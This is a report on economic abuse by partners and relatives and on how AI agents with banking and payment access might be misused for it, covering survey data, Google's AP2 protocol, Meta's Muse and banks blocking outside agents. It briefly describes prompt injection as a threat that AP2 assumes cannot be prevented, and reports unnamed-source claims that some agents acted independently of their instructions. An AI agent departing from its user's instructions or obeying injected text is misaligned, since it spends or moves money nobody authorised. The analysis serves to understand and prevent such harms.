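# Economic abuse carried out through AI agents with payment and banking access

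## What is economic abuse, and how common is it?

Economic abuse means controlling, exploiting or sabotaging another person's ability to get, use or keep money and the things it buys. The abuser is usually a partner, a former partner or a relative. Long-standing methods include taking cash from a purse and selling someone's jewellery. A partner who knows a woman's banking login can also use a phone to read her balance, move her wages or apply for credit in her name. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a user's instruction by using software, accounts and websites. It could do several of these things for an abuser once it has access to the accounts.

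The term "economic abuse" dates from the late 1980s, when it appeared on the Duluth Power and Control Wheel, a diagram of abusers' tactics. *What's yours is mine*, a 2008 report by Nicola Sharp for the charity Refuge, noted that academic work on domestic violence had concentrated on physical violence and neglected the wheel's other tactics. *Understanding the economics of abuse*, which she later published as Sharp-Jeffs, cites a 2018 review that found only 46 quantitative articles worldwide, of which 14 gave a clear definition.

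She also distinguishes economic abuse from financial abuse, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. She treats financial abuse as the part of economic abuse that concerns money itself, such as accounts, income, debts and credit ratings. Economic abuse also covers the things a person needs money for, such as a car, a phone, heating or a place to live. By this definition, a man who has his partner's electricity cut off is abusing her economically even if he never touches her bank account.

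Economic abuse differs from ordinary disagreement about money. Couples often argue about spending, and often one partner earns more, keeps the accounts or objects to a purchase. It becomes abuse when one person controls the other's money and makes them suffer for refusing. *Counting the Cost* (Wilson-Garwood, 2025), a report for the British charity Surviving Economic Abuse, treats coercion as central, with abusers punishing a partner who does not comply or threatening to. For example, a spending limit of £200 a month is a budget if two people set it together, both follow it and can both reopen the decision. It is abuse if one of them imposes it, exempts himself and demands receipts from a partner who is afraid of him. People also disagree about what counts as abuse. In a survey that the Home Office published under the title *Controlling spending is not abuse say a fifth of young men*, one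 in five young men did not consider such control abuse.

### Restriction, exploitation and sabotage

Surviving Economic Abuse sorts economic abuse into three forms, and Wilson-Garwood quotes women who experienced each. Restriction limits a person's access to money and goods. One woman's partner took her whole salary and, when she asked for lunch money, gave her exactly £3 for a supermarket meal deal. She made excuses when colleagues invited her out. Exploitation uses another person's resources for the abuser's benefit. A second woman is still repaying debts that her former husband ran up and for which she is liable. Sabotage destroys what a person has or creates new costs for them. A third woman's partner rang within minutes of her graduation ceremony to say he had crashed her new car, she says deliberately, and the repairs cost her £5,000.

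Researchers have not settled whether sabotage should be its own category. Sharp-Jeffs accepts that keeping a partner out of work is a kind of restriction, but argues that smashing belongings she must then replace fits neither of the other two categories. The three forms often occur together. Of the women in Wilson-Garwood's data who had experienced economic abuse in the past year, 42% had experienced all three forms and 36% only one.

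Economic abuse can form part of coercive control, a continuing pattern of acts by which one person dominates another's daily life. Leaving a controlling partner takes money (for a deposit, a train fare, a phone he does not pay for), so an abuser who drains or blocks that money makes it harder to leave. Wilson-Garwood reports that 23% of the affected women said the economic abuse had prevented them from leaving, rising to 31% among those who had experienced restriction. Evan Stark, whose book *Coercive Control* (2007) did much to popularize the idea, also observed that economic abuse is "structural" and does not depend on physical proximity, according to Sharp-Jeffs. An abuser can continue it from another address. In the survey, 9% of women reported economic abuse by a current partner in the past year and 8% by a former one, which is consistent with Stark's observation. Economic abuse can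 also occur without violence, and some 44% of the affected women reported no other form of domestic abuse.

### How researchers and the law define it

*Development of the Scale of Economic Abuse* (Adams, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) introduced the first questionnaire on economic abuse. It defines economic abuse as behaviour that controls a person's ability to acquire, use or maintain economic resources, and so threatens their security and capacity to support themselves. Most later studies borrow this definition. The work grew out of a master's thesis, *The Development of the Scale of Economic Abuse* (Adams, 2005). The researchers used face-to-face interviews with 103 survivors of domestic abuse to narrow 120 candidate questions to 28 items, 17 on economic control and 11 on economic exploitation. The items include keeping a woman from her bank accounts, paying bills in her name late, and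 building up debt in her name.

Adams later criticised her own scale for labelling only one group of items "control", when all of them involve control. Adams, Greeson and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised Scale of Economic Abuse (SEA2)*, therefore cut the list to 14 items, grouped under restriction and exploitation, and tested it on 248 women seeking help for partner violence. Statistical tests supported the two-part structure, and scores were related to the women's material dependence on the abuser and their outstanding debts. EMERGE's *Revised Scale of Economic Abuse (SEA2)*, an entry in an American library of survey measures, reproduces the questions. Each asks how often, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "very often", a partner did such things as deciding how the woman could spend money, demanding receipts or change, or taking out a loan in her name without permission. The frequency scale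 helps researchers distinguish occasional abuse from a sustained pattern. The measure is limited in that it covers only women and their partners and was tested in the United States.

Section 1(4) of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 defines economic abuse as any behaviour that has a "substantial adverse effect" on someone's ability to acquire, use or maintain money or other property, or to obtain goods or services. Both people must be 16 or over and "personally connected", which covers spouses, partners, former partners, parents of the same child, and relatives. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Economic abuse and the Domestic Abuse Act* makes clear that this definition applies to England and Wales, although it is often called a UK definition. The section does not specify how the abuse must be carried out, so on a plain reading it covers abuse through software as well as abuse in person at a bank.

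Under the Act, abusive behaviour can be a single incident or a course of conduct. But according to the government's explanatory notes to the Bill, the word "substantial" was meant to exclude isolated incidents, such as damaging a car or not disclosing financial information. Sharp-Jeffs called the two positions inconsistent. Anyone who sees only one transaction at a time, as a bank's payment system does, will also have difficulty judging whether a single act is abuse.

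### How many people it affects

The largest recent estimate for British women comes from Ipsos UK, a market research company, working for Surviving Economic Abuse. Between 25 October and 1 November 2024, it surveyed 2,849 women aged 18 and over from an opt-in online panel. Ipsos set quotas for age, region and working status, added extra respondents from ethnic minorities, and weighted the answers to match the population. Wilson-Garwood reports that 15% had experienced at least one economically abusive behaviour from a partner or former partner in the previous 12 months, equivalent to 4.1 million women. Exploitation affected 11%, sabotage 10% and restriction 9%. One in 22 said a partner had controlled or restricted her personal bank account.

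Women were counted if they reported even one behaviour, so the 15% covers very different experiences. Of the affected women, 72% said the abuse had harmed them, which may be a better guide to serious cases. That is roughly 11% of all women, or about one in nine.

Younger women report far more economic abuse. In March 2026 Ipsos surveyed 1,992 women and girls aged 16 to 24 through its online panel, with quotas for age, region and ethnicity. Surviving Economic Abuse's *One in three girls experiences economic abuse before 18* reports that 36% had experienced economic abuse in the past 12 months, as had 31% of those aged 16 to 18. The 2024 survey found a similar rate, 38%, among women aged 18 to 24. On a narrower measure from the 2026 survey, LBC's *Digital financial products used as 'weapons of abuse' against women and girls* reports that 19% had experienced abuse through a digital financial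 product such as a banking app, an online payment service or digital credit. Partners had denied 12% access to login details and controlled the digital wallets of 12% (the groups may overlap), and 7% said a partner had taken out credit in their name without their consent or because they were too scared to refuse.

Such totals depend a good deal on the questions asked, because more respondents will recognise something on a longer, broader list of behaviours. Surviving Economic Abuse's *SEA 2026 Young People's Impact Poll* (2026) lists 22. They include theft and threats to share explicit images, but also repeatedly asking for money and not paying all of it back, which plenty of young people might recognise from relationships they would not call abusive.

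### Why other totals differ

The official figures are much lower. *Domestic abuse prevalence and trends, England and Wales* (2025), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that 2.7% of people aged 16 and over experienced economic abuse in the year to March 2025, and that 11.0% had experienced it since the age of 16. These figures come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a face-to-face survey (ONS, 2025) that counts men as well as women, and abuse by relatives as well as partners.

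Including men lowers the Crime Survey's rate, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if every person behind the 2.7% were a woman, the rate among women would be only a little over 5%, a third of the charity's figure. The rest of the gap most likely comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Ipsos's invitation in 2024 described the survey as being about abusive behaviours from a partner or ex-partner, so women who had experienced them may have been more willing to take part. The Crime Survey is about crime in general, and people may be less ready to mention how a partner handles money. Neither source gives the true rate, and the 2.7% and 15% may be better read as measures of different things.

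The ONS introduced new questions about domestic abuse for the year to March 2024. Today's Family Lawyer's *1 in 4 experience domestic abuse* quotes its explanation that these cover a wider range of acts, including deliberately getting someone into debt. According to BBC News' *Millions more counted as domestic abuse victims as definition widens*, the change raised the estimate of people who had suffered any domestic abuse since age 16 from 10 million to more than 12 million, and researchers warned that not all of the behaviour was criminal. A less important difference is that *Young adults are twice as likely to miss economic abuse red flags* (Jones, 2025) gives 4.2 million affected women, while Wilson-Garwood gives 4.1 million.

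The claim that 99% of domestic abuse cases involve financial abuse is more misleading. It comes from the 2008 scale, on which 99% of 103 women had experienced economic abuse. But all of them were using domestic abuse services, and the scale asked about the whole relationship. Sharp-Jeffs records similar results from later samples of the same kind, 94% of 120 women and 96% of 248. These percentages show that women who reach services have nearly always experienced economic abuse as well. They do not measure how common it is in the general population, or even among everyone who suffers domestic abuse. In the 2024 survey, Wilson-Garwood found economic abuse among 71% of the women who reported some other form of abuse.

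### Men, disabled people, migrants and older people

There is little research on economic abuse of men. The Adams scales and both Ipsos surveys cover only women. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) estimates that 7.6% of men and 11.5% of women experienced domestic abuse of any kind in the year to March 2026, but gives no separate figure for economic abuse. Men are therefore a large share of the people the survey counts as having experienced domestic abuse. In *New ONS crime data fails to capture full spectrum of VAWG*, the campaigning coalition End Violence Against Women objects that such counts don't show how much more harmful and frequent the abuse of women tends to be.

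The evidence is firmer for disabled women. Wilson-Garwood reports an economic abuse rate of 23% among disabled women, compared with 13% among other women. Abusers often exploit the support a disabled woman needs. Fifteen percent of disabled women said a partner had stopped them from getting benefits due to them or their children, compared with 4% of non-disabled women. Among women whose partner had economically abused them, 29% of disabled women said a family member had done so too, compared with 10% of non-disabled women.

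In the 2024 survey, the rate of economic abuse was 24% among women from ethnic minorities, more than twice the rate among White women. Partners had withheld a passport or identity papers from 8% of women from ethnic minorities and 3% of all women. The survey has no rate for migrants because it did not cover immigration status. Some migrant women cannot open a bank account, so a partner's account is the only one in the household.

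Reported abuse falls with age, to 5% among women over 65. That figure probably understates the abuse older people experience, because the survey counted abuse by relatives only for women whom a current or former partner had also abused. It would not count a widow whose only abuser is a son living off her pension.

### The instructing user, the affected person and five requests

In this report, the instructing user is the person who gives an AI agent its task. An affected person is anyone else whose money, credit or privacy the agent's action affects. Neither term implies wrongdoing or harm. If a father asks his daughter to pay his gas bill and she has an agent do it, she is the instructing user and he is an affected person.

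Five requests that someone might make to an AI agent closely match behaviour that researchers already ask about, although neither SEA2 nor the 2026 list has an item about AI agents.

- Capping spending: setting a limit on what the affected person can spend. In SEA2, as EMERGE prints it, the matching item is a partner who decides how a woman may use her money.
- Redirecting income: sending wages, benefits or savings to an account that the affected person cannot use. Wilson-Garwood counts wages paid into the abuser's account as exploitation.
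- Cancelling cards: cutting off the means of payment, a form of restriction close to the 2008 item on keeping a woman from her bank accounts.
- Monitoring transactions: watching what the affected person buys, where and when. The older equivalent is the demand for receipts, and the 2026 list from Surviving Economic Abuse adds looking into a partner's accounts without her consent.
- Running up debt: borrowing or buying on credit in the affected person's name. When someone close to her does this by fraud, force, threat or pressure, the result is coerced debt, which 4% of women reported in the 2024 survey.

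## What access do AI agents have to bank accounts and payments?

An AI agent needs different permissions to read a statement, pay a shop or cancel a card, and an account holder can often grant one without the others. The agent can get access through a read-only connection, the user's own bank login, a stored card, an assistant run by the bank, or a payment mandate, which is a signed digital record of what an agent may buy or pay, for whom and within what limits.

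### Read-only connections and the user's own login

Read-only access lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money or change settings. An agent usually gets it through open banking, the regulated connections that let other companies read an account holder's data or, with a separate permission, start payments. The account holder approves the connection with the bank, so the bank knows which company is collecting the data, but not what the agent does with it or who reads the results. The holder can end the access by withdrawing consent, usually in the app or with the bank.

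Read-only access carries little risk of theft, but a list of transactions shows where someone shops, when she travelled and whether she has paid a solicitor or put down a deposit on a flat. On a joint account, it shows both holders' spending, whichever of them set up the connection.

The user's own login gives an agent far wider access. The user hands over a username and password, and the agent opens the bank's website in a browser as a person would. It can see every page the customer can see and try anything the site offers, which may include transfers, card controls and loan applications. The bank may still ask for a code or a fingerprint, which will stop some attempts. Otherwise, the agent looks like the customer to the bank. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cites sources who say that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's actions in an account.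 The customer can end this access by changing the password and closing any open sessions, but a woman whose partner gave her login to an agent would first have to find out that he had done so.

### Stored cards, Muse and banks' own assistants

An agent can buy things with a stored card without access to the bank account, so it cannot see the balance or the cardholder's other purchases. The agent's provider or a checkout service holds the card details or a token, which is a substitute for the card number. The bank sees a card payment, often with no sign that software placed the order. The cardholder can remove the card from the service or ask the bank to block it.

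Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* reports that Muse pays through Link, a checkout product from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card for each purchase to avoid exposing the real card details. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when it needs approval.

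Adults in the UK can now use Muse too. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that the user must approve every purchase. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. A separate security agent checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. Muse records everything it does, and the user can disconnect a service at any time.

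Reports differ on whether Meta's Muse AI connects to banks. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, relayed a pre-launch report that Muse would track expenses in users' bank accounts. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* states that it can access those accounts and act in them. Meta's UK announcement describes connecting email, calendars and retailers' apps. Meta also stores usernames and passwords, which Muse can use without revealing them to the AI model. If Muse does access bank accounts, it most likely does so by signing in as the customer.

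The controls Meta describes all belong to the user instructing the agent, who approves the purchase, sees the record and can withdraw permission. If a man has the agent use his wife's stored card, none of these controls would involve her in the decision, and she might learn of the purchase only from her statement. Hiding a password from the AI model reduces the risk of a leak but does not verify that the password belongs to the person who entered it. One precaution, which Meta presents as ordinary security, could help someone in her position. Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in connected email accounts, so an agent with access to her inbox should not be able to use them to get into her other accounts.

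A bank's own assistant works inside the bank's systems. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building one called Smart Cash, which automatically moves spare cash between accounts (a "sweep"), and that the brokerage Charles Schwab is rolling out another called Charley. The bank decides what its assistant can see and do, and it can log each action and switch the assistant off. The bank also has information that an outside company may lack, such as which accounts are joint and whose name is on each card.

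### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login, are now developing it further. Online payment normally assumes that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that when an agent clicks instead, the shop cannot be sure that the customer authorised the purchase, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

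AP2 handles this with two signed records. The agent gives the shop a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and gives the companies that handle the money a payment mandate, which covers the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles, though one company can play several of them. The roles are the agent, the shop, the shop's payment processor, a "credential provider" (for example, a digital wallet that holds the user's card) and a "trusted surface", the screen on which the user approves the purchase. The trusted surface must run on conventional software, not a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hijacks an agent by planting text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page.

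When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows.

1. The user gives the agent a shopping task. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of it, called the checkout.
2. The agent picks one of the user's payment methods and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, checks the user's identity (with a fingerprint, for example) and asks for consent.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's cryptographic key. In a variant of the scheme, the agent's provider signs with its own key and so vouches that it obtained consent.
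5. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the cart. Its payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
7. Once the payment goes through, the shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A hash links the two mandates. It is a short code computed from a document, and changing any item or price in the checkout would change it. The shop can use it to confirm that the user approved this exact cart, and the payment companies can confirm that the payment belongs to that cart without seeing its contents. A bank in this chain may learn the shop, the amount and the card, but not the goods. AP2 also allows, but does not require, a signal to the card issuer that an agent was involved.

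Users can also approve a purchase in advance. They sign "open" mandates that set conditions, and when the agent finds something that fits, it signs "closed" mandates with its own key. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user allows the agent to buy one model of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200. The permission lasts an hour, and the agent finds the shoes at $199. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the user's conditions before they accept the order. If the shop is unsure that the order meets the conditions, it can ask the user to approve the purchase directly.

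An open mandate can also permit repeated payments, such as one a month up to a total budget, so it may stay active for a long time. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that will let the agent finish its task. It also advises agents' providers to let users manage active mandates and to notify users, as Muse does, about what the agent is doing.

### What a signed mandate leaves out

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a closed mandate to identify the purchase, the shop, the amount and the payment method. The mandate may also include a payment date, its creation and expiry times, the company that starts the payment, and "risk data". Conditions in an open mandate can restrict these same details, set a budget, control how often the agent may pay, and tie the payment to a particular order.

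AP2 defines no field for a joint account holder, a cardholder other than the user, or anyone else with a stake in the money. In the trainers example, the records include the shoe size (a women's 9) and the last four digits of the card, but nothing to show whether the card draws on a joint account.

A company could probably add this information. "Risk data" is an open-ended field for warning signs that the trusted surface collects, and it might hold a note that the account is joint. Developers can also define new conditions if they specify the format and how to test each one. For example, a condition might require a second holder's approval for any purchase above £500, but it would be useful only if the companies that check mandates recognised it.

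AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to a separate shopping standard, for which it recommends the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), so a shop might record other people there, such as the recipient of a parcel. According to UCP's documentation, the checkout mandate is meant to protect the business and the payment mandate to protect the funds. This is a reasonable design for stopping a faulty or hijacked agent from spending money its user never agreed to spend, but it does not settle whose agreement should count when the money belongs to two people.

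The signature is good evidence that somebody passed an identity check and approved a purchase, but not that they did so freely. A woman who presses her thumb to the phone while her partner stands over her produces a valid mandate. So might a partner who can unlock her phone and approve the purchase himself. AP2 describes the combined records as "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny them later. That protects an honest shop, but it could also count against the woman if she disputes the payment.

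AP2 also covers only checkout payments. It has no mandate for lowering another person's spending limit, cancelling her card, moving her wages or applying for a loan. Of the five requests described earlier, it covers only running up debt, and only when the debt comes from purchases.

### American banks restrict outside agents

Several large American financial firms said in October 2026 that they were restricting outside AI agents. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on an earnings call on 13 October that the bank was "not going to allow just any outside agent to come in" because it was too risky for clients and the bank, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). A Chase spokesperson told Axios that customers should not share their login details.

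Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions through its digital platforms, according to a statement reported in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. It does allow limited read-only access through approved open banking providers.

Bank of America's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* adds, citing The Paypers, that the bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises.

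Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking unauthorised agents because it wanted control over authentication and its customers' experience. IBTimes UK reports that Schwab was stopping attempts by major agents, including Muse, in the "tens and twenties" each week, which Wurster described as "not many". That is a low number for a large brokerage, though it includes only the agents that Schwab detected. Use may grow, since PYMNTS reports that 37% of the heaviest AI users already rely on AI above other tools to handle their finances, although these users are not typical customers.

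Schwab is also developing its own connection for outside AI tools, which would let them retrieve balances and do research but not start transactions. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. The protocol does not by itself make a connection read-only, so blocking transactions depends on the permissions Schwab sets.

The more alarming claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, whom Mills cited on 22 October. They said major banks were detecting outside agents inside customers' accounts, generally using logins the customers had supplied. They also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions, and that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said only that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our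 platforms".

Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that two people confirmed to Reuters on the same day that major banks were blocking agents. It adds that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The unnamed sources disagree on how well banks can detect agents. Those who spoke to Mills said banks struggle to do this, while a banking source told Reuters that banks typically detect and block agents that use customers' logins. Both may be right if banks catch the obvious cases and miss others. Mills does not say how many accounts were affected, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

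In this coverage, "unauthorised" mostly means that the bank had not approved the agent. The customer usually had, and the source who spoke to Reuters doubted that the word fits when a customer has shared the login. Some bank terms may leave the customer with the loss in such a case. Banks worry mainly about agents that depart from their users' instructions. In economic abuse, the agent may follow its user's instructions exactly and harm someone else, so even a bank that is very good at detecting such departures could miss the abuse.

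Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. An abuser cannot use a read-only agent to empty an account or cancel a card, but can use it to monitor every transaction. Monitoring may become easier, because an approved connection is likely to be more reliable than a login that the bank keeps blocking.

### What access each request would need

The table shows the access each of the five requests would need. "Account control" means the power to change settings or move money. An agent could get it from the user's own login, or from a bank's assistant if the bank allowed it. Some of the harm needs no access to the affected person's bank account. For example, an employer can change where it pays her wages, and a lender may accept an application based on her personal details. Her bank would not see either step as it happened, so blocking agents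 from her account would not prevent them.

| Request | Access it would take | Is read-only access enough? | Could an AP2 mandate authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping spending | Account control, including card or account limits | No | No. A mandate's budget limits the agent's spending, not another person's |
| Redirecting income | Account control or permission to start payments; none at the bank if the employer or benefits office changes the destination | No | No. It pays shops for purchases |
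| Cancelling cards | Account control, including card management | No | No |
| Monitoring transactions | Permission to see balances and transactions | Yes | No. Its receipts cover only the purchases made under it |
| Running up debt | A stored card or payment mandate for purchases on credit; personal details and a lender's approval for a new loan | No | Yes for purchases on credit, no for a loan application |

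## How are banking apps already used for abuse, and what would an agent change?

Abusers already restrict, take and watch other people's money without AI agents, mostly through ordinary banking and payment apps and sometimes with just a phone call. Three American studies describe these methods, using a support clinic's records, tests of the apps and complaints to a regulator. Rosanna Bellini, a researcher at Cornell University, worked on all three, so they share some categories and assumptions and are not fully independent.

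### What survivors told a technology clinic

In *Paying the Price*, Bellini (2023) analysed records from the Clinic to End Tech Abuse, a New York service where trained volunteers help people whose partners have used technology against them. She searched case files from 2018 to 2022 for words related to money and found 158 clients who had described financial abuse in 174 consultations. She also interviewed 16 professionals who work with such clients, including family lawyers, financial planners and customer support staff, and asked them what the abusers were trying to achieve.

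She sorted the abusers' methods by four aims: exploiting, monitoring, restricting and sabotaging a survivor's finances. Surviving Economic Abuse's three forms cover all of these except monitoring. A single act can serve several aims. The professionals thought restriction was the most common.

Many of the abusers did not have to break into an account. Some owned all the household's accounts, and one survivor whose abuser did so described herself as "invisible to the banks and utility providers". Others had persuaded a survivor to add them to her credit card as an authorised user, which let them spend while she remained liable for the bill. Some needed no access, including one who made a false report to a benefits agency, after which the survivor's payments stopped.

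The study is good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often. Most of the clients were women who had already left the abuser, and all had gone to the clinic with a technology problem. The evidence on motives is weaker because it comes from the professionals, only five of whom had worked with people who admitted to the abuse.

### The abuser who needs only the ordinary app

*The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Bellini, Lee and colleagues, 2023) assumes an abuser who knows the victim and lacks technical skill, whereas much of computer security assumes a skilled stranger. The paper calls this abuser "UI-bound", meaning limited to the user interface, the screens and buttons that every customer sees.

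Such an abuser succeeds because he knows his partner's birthday and routines, often knows her passcode, and can pick up her phone. A bank identifies customers by something they know, something they have (such as a phone) or something about their body (such as a fingerprint). Bellini's clinic records include abusers who got past each of these checks. Once an abuser has done so, what he does in the app looks to the bank like his partner managing her money.

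Between February 2022 and January 2023, the researchers tested 13 mobile banking apps and 17 peer-to-peer payment apps, which let people send money directly to each other. They played an abuser who can get hold of the survivor's phone, then one who has lost that access and acts from a distance.

The banking apps did better than the payment apps, but both had gaps. When someone added a new fingerprint or face to the phone, all 13 banking apps signed the user out, though four did not explain why. None of the 17 payment apps reacted. Eleven banking apps let anyone who was signed in freeze a card immediately, with no further check. Five payment apps showed other people descriptions of a user's transactions by default. None of the 30 apps blocked abusive messages sent with a payment.

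The payment apps' terms offered survivors little help. Eleven of the apps made account holders responsible for whatever anyone else did with their login. Some of the 12 financial professionals the researchers interviewed took a similar view. A security contractor compared sharing login details with giving somebody the keys to your Ferrari. Warning people not to share passwords does little to help a woman who is afraid of the partner demanding hers, though it is reasonable advice about strangers.

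The audit examined what the apps allowed but did not measure how often abusers took advantage of it. The researchers tested only banking apps they already used, though these included apps from six of the ten largest American consumer banks. The tests are more than three years old, so companies may have fixed particular flaws. The general problem is likely to last longer, because neither a stricter identity check nor a signed AP2 mandate can show that the customer is acting freely.

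The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that signs in with a customer's login, because the person instructing it supplies the personal knowledge and the agent operates the app.

### What people complain about to a regulator

*Shortchanged* (Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues, 2024) looked for abuse in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator that takes up consumers' disputes with financial companies. Four of the five authors worked at JPMorgan Chase, though the findings do not reflect well on banks.

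The researchers downloaded 2.76 million complaints in June 2022, of which 973,860 included the customer's own account of events. They searched these accounts for words about partners near words about abuse, checked the matches by hand and kept 288. Software then grouped complaints with similar wording, and the researchers read samples from the most promising groups. After six rounds they had 513 relevant complaints, or 464 without duplicates and resubmissions. The original keyword search would have missed 221 of the 513. Only one complainant called the experience "financial abuse", so a bank that waits for customers to use the term will miss nearly all of them.

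The most common problem, in 186 complaints, was that the abuser had opened an account in the complainant's name. In another 141, the abuser had neglected a financial duty, such as paying child support. Only four complaints were about being kept out of an account, even though Bellini's interviewees thought restriction was the most common aim. This is probably because people complain to a financial regulator when an unfamiliar debt appears on their credit report, whereas someone whose husband holds every account may have no bank to complain about.

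The researchers also had only one side of each story, and some of the 141 cases may be ordinary disputes after a divorce. Complainants named ex-wives (24%) nearly as often as ex-husbands (32%), so the group differs from the clinic's clients, most of whom were women.

The study's most useful findings concern how companies responded when people asked for help. One complainant reported that an ex-boyfriend had stolen her phone, turned off her notifications and sent himself $10,000. The payment company decided this was not fraud because the two had exchanged money before. Staff at other companies told complainants to take the matter up with the abuser, which could put the complainants in danger.

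### Capping spending

One form of abuse is restriction, in which an abuser caps a partner's spending. Her card may be refused, or her money may run out before the end of the month. Some of the clinic's clients had no income except what they called an allowance, which the abuser paid in cash, by cheque or onto a top-up card. When they asked for more, he refused. Sometimes the abuser only needs to threaten to cut off access. One client used a card on her ex-husband's credit account, and he kept threatening to remove her if she upset him.

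Transaction records don't show threats, so a fixed monthly transfer looks the same whether both partners chose it or one imposed it. People have a better chance of noticing abuse. A friend may hear that a woman cannot afford a bus fare, or a bank employee may notice that her partner answers every question for her. Surviving Economic Abuse's guide for bank staff, *Understanding and identifying economic abuse*, lists a partner answering for the customer as a warning sign, along with customers who seem frightened or don't know about recent transactions in their name. The guide adds that all these signs can have innocent explanations. Most of them also depend on staff seeing or hearing the customer, which they cannot do when someone changes a limit in an app.

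### Redirecting income

One of the clinic's clients lost two weeks' salary after her husband called her employer. He gave what he said were the correct details for "our" joint account, and the employer changed the payment without checking with her. She found out when she returned to work. Bellini found that employers resisted replacing the lost pay in such cases, and that there was little time to reverse a transfer.

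When payday comes, the affected person receives no money. This is exploitation if the abuser spends the money and restriction if he keeps it out of her reach, and it is often both. The best time to stop it is before payday, when payroll staff receive the new details and could call her on a number already on file. Later, her own bank could notice that her usual salary has not arrived, and the receiving bank might see wages in one person's name entering another person's account, but neither would know why. Some couples pool their income willingly, although Surviving Economic Abuse tells bank staff to look out for customers whose income goes to a partner's account.

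### Cancelling cards

An abuser who freezes or cancels a card can leave someone at a checkout unable to pay. She may be able to unfreeze a card herself if she can still get into the app. A cancellation can do more lasting damage. One survivor's partner closed her oldest credit card account, the company refused to reopen it, and her credit score fell. Closing an account in this way restricts her spending straight away and also sabotages her credit.

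A bank can see at once that a card has been frozen, but it has little reason to suspect abuse because people freeze cards every day when they lose a wallet. Freezing a card quickly protects them from thieves, so banks have good reason to keep the process simple. Bellini and colleagues suggest asking an extra question that only the customer should be able to answer, at least where someone may have taken over the phone or account. That might slow an abuser down, but a partner is likely to know the answer. A notice sent to an email address or phone number that only the cardholder controls would probably help more, because she could learn of the freeze before she tried to pay.

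### Monitoring transactions

Monitoring can go unnoticed for a long time, and the affected person often finds out only when her partner asks about a purchase she never mentioned. One of Bellini's interviewees described abusers who needed to know about "every transaction, every restaurant", and other interviewees knew survivors who had started paying in cash to avoid leaving a record. Interviewees also said that abusers in a court case against the survivor were often keen to keep watching her.

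Monitoring is a separate category in Bellini's scheme, but it also supports restriction, since someone who expects questions about every purchase may stop buying things. It is the hardest of the four for a bank to detect because no money moves, no setting changes, and on a joint account the other holder is entitled to look. *What is Financial Abuse?*, a guide from the American National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), recommends account alerts for spotting purchases and failed logins, but warns survivors not to send them to a phone or email address that the abuser can check. A successful login from a familiar phone may not trigger an alert.

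Bankwest's *Almost half of West Australians have experienced technology-facilitated abuse* (2026) reports that four in ten people surveyed did not class opening a partner's banking app without permission as abuse. Friends who hold this view are less likely to step in. Among millennials and Generation X, 23% said a partner had used banking information to monitor or control their spending.

### There is no documented case involving an agent

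A limited search of news coverage found no documented case of an abuser using an AI agent to control, monitor or take another person's money. The nearest cases are in The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns*, where the British charity Refuge describes abusers who tracked women through smartwatches, controlled their heating and lights, and used AI tools to impersonate people or manipulate evidence.

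The lack of cases is weak evidence that abusers aren't using agents. Consumer agents that can pay for things, such as Muse, are new, and court cases and research take years to appear. Banks may also fail to detect an agent. The affected person would see a frozen card or a missing payment, much as she would if her partner had done it by hand, and might never learn that an agent was involved. Perhaps few abusers have tried using one, because the ordinary app already does what they want.

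### What an agent would change

Without a case to study, we have to infer the effect of an agent. We call a change "shown" if researchers or companies have documented it, "plausible" if it follows from facts they have documented separately, and "speculative" if it depends on a guess about how people or agents will behave.

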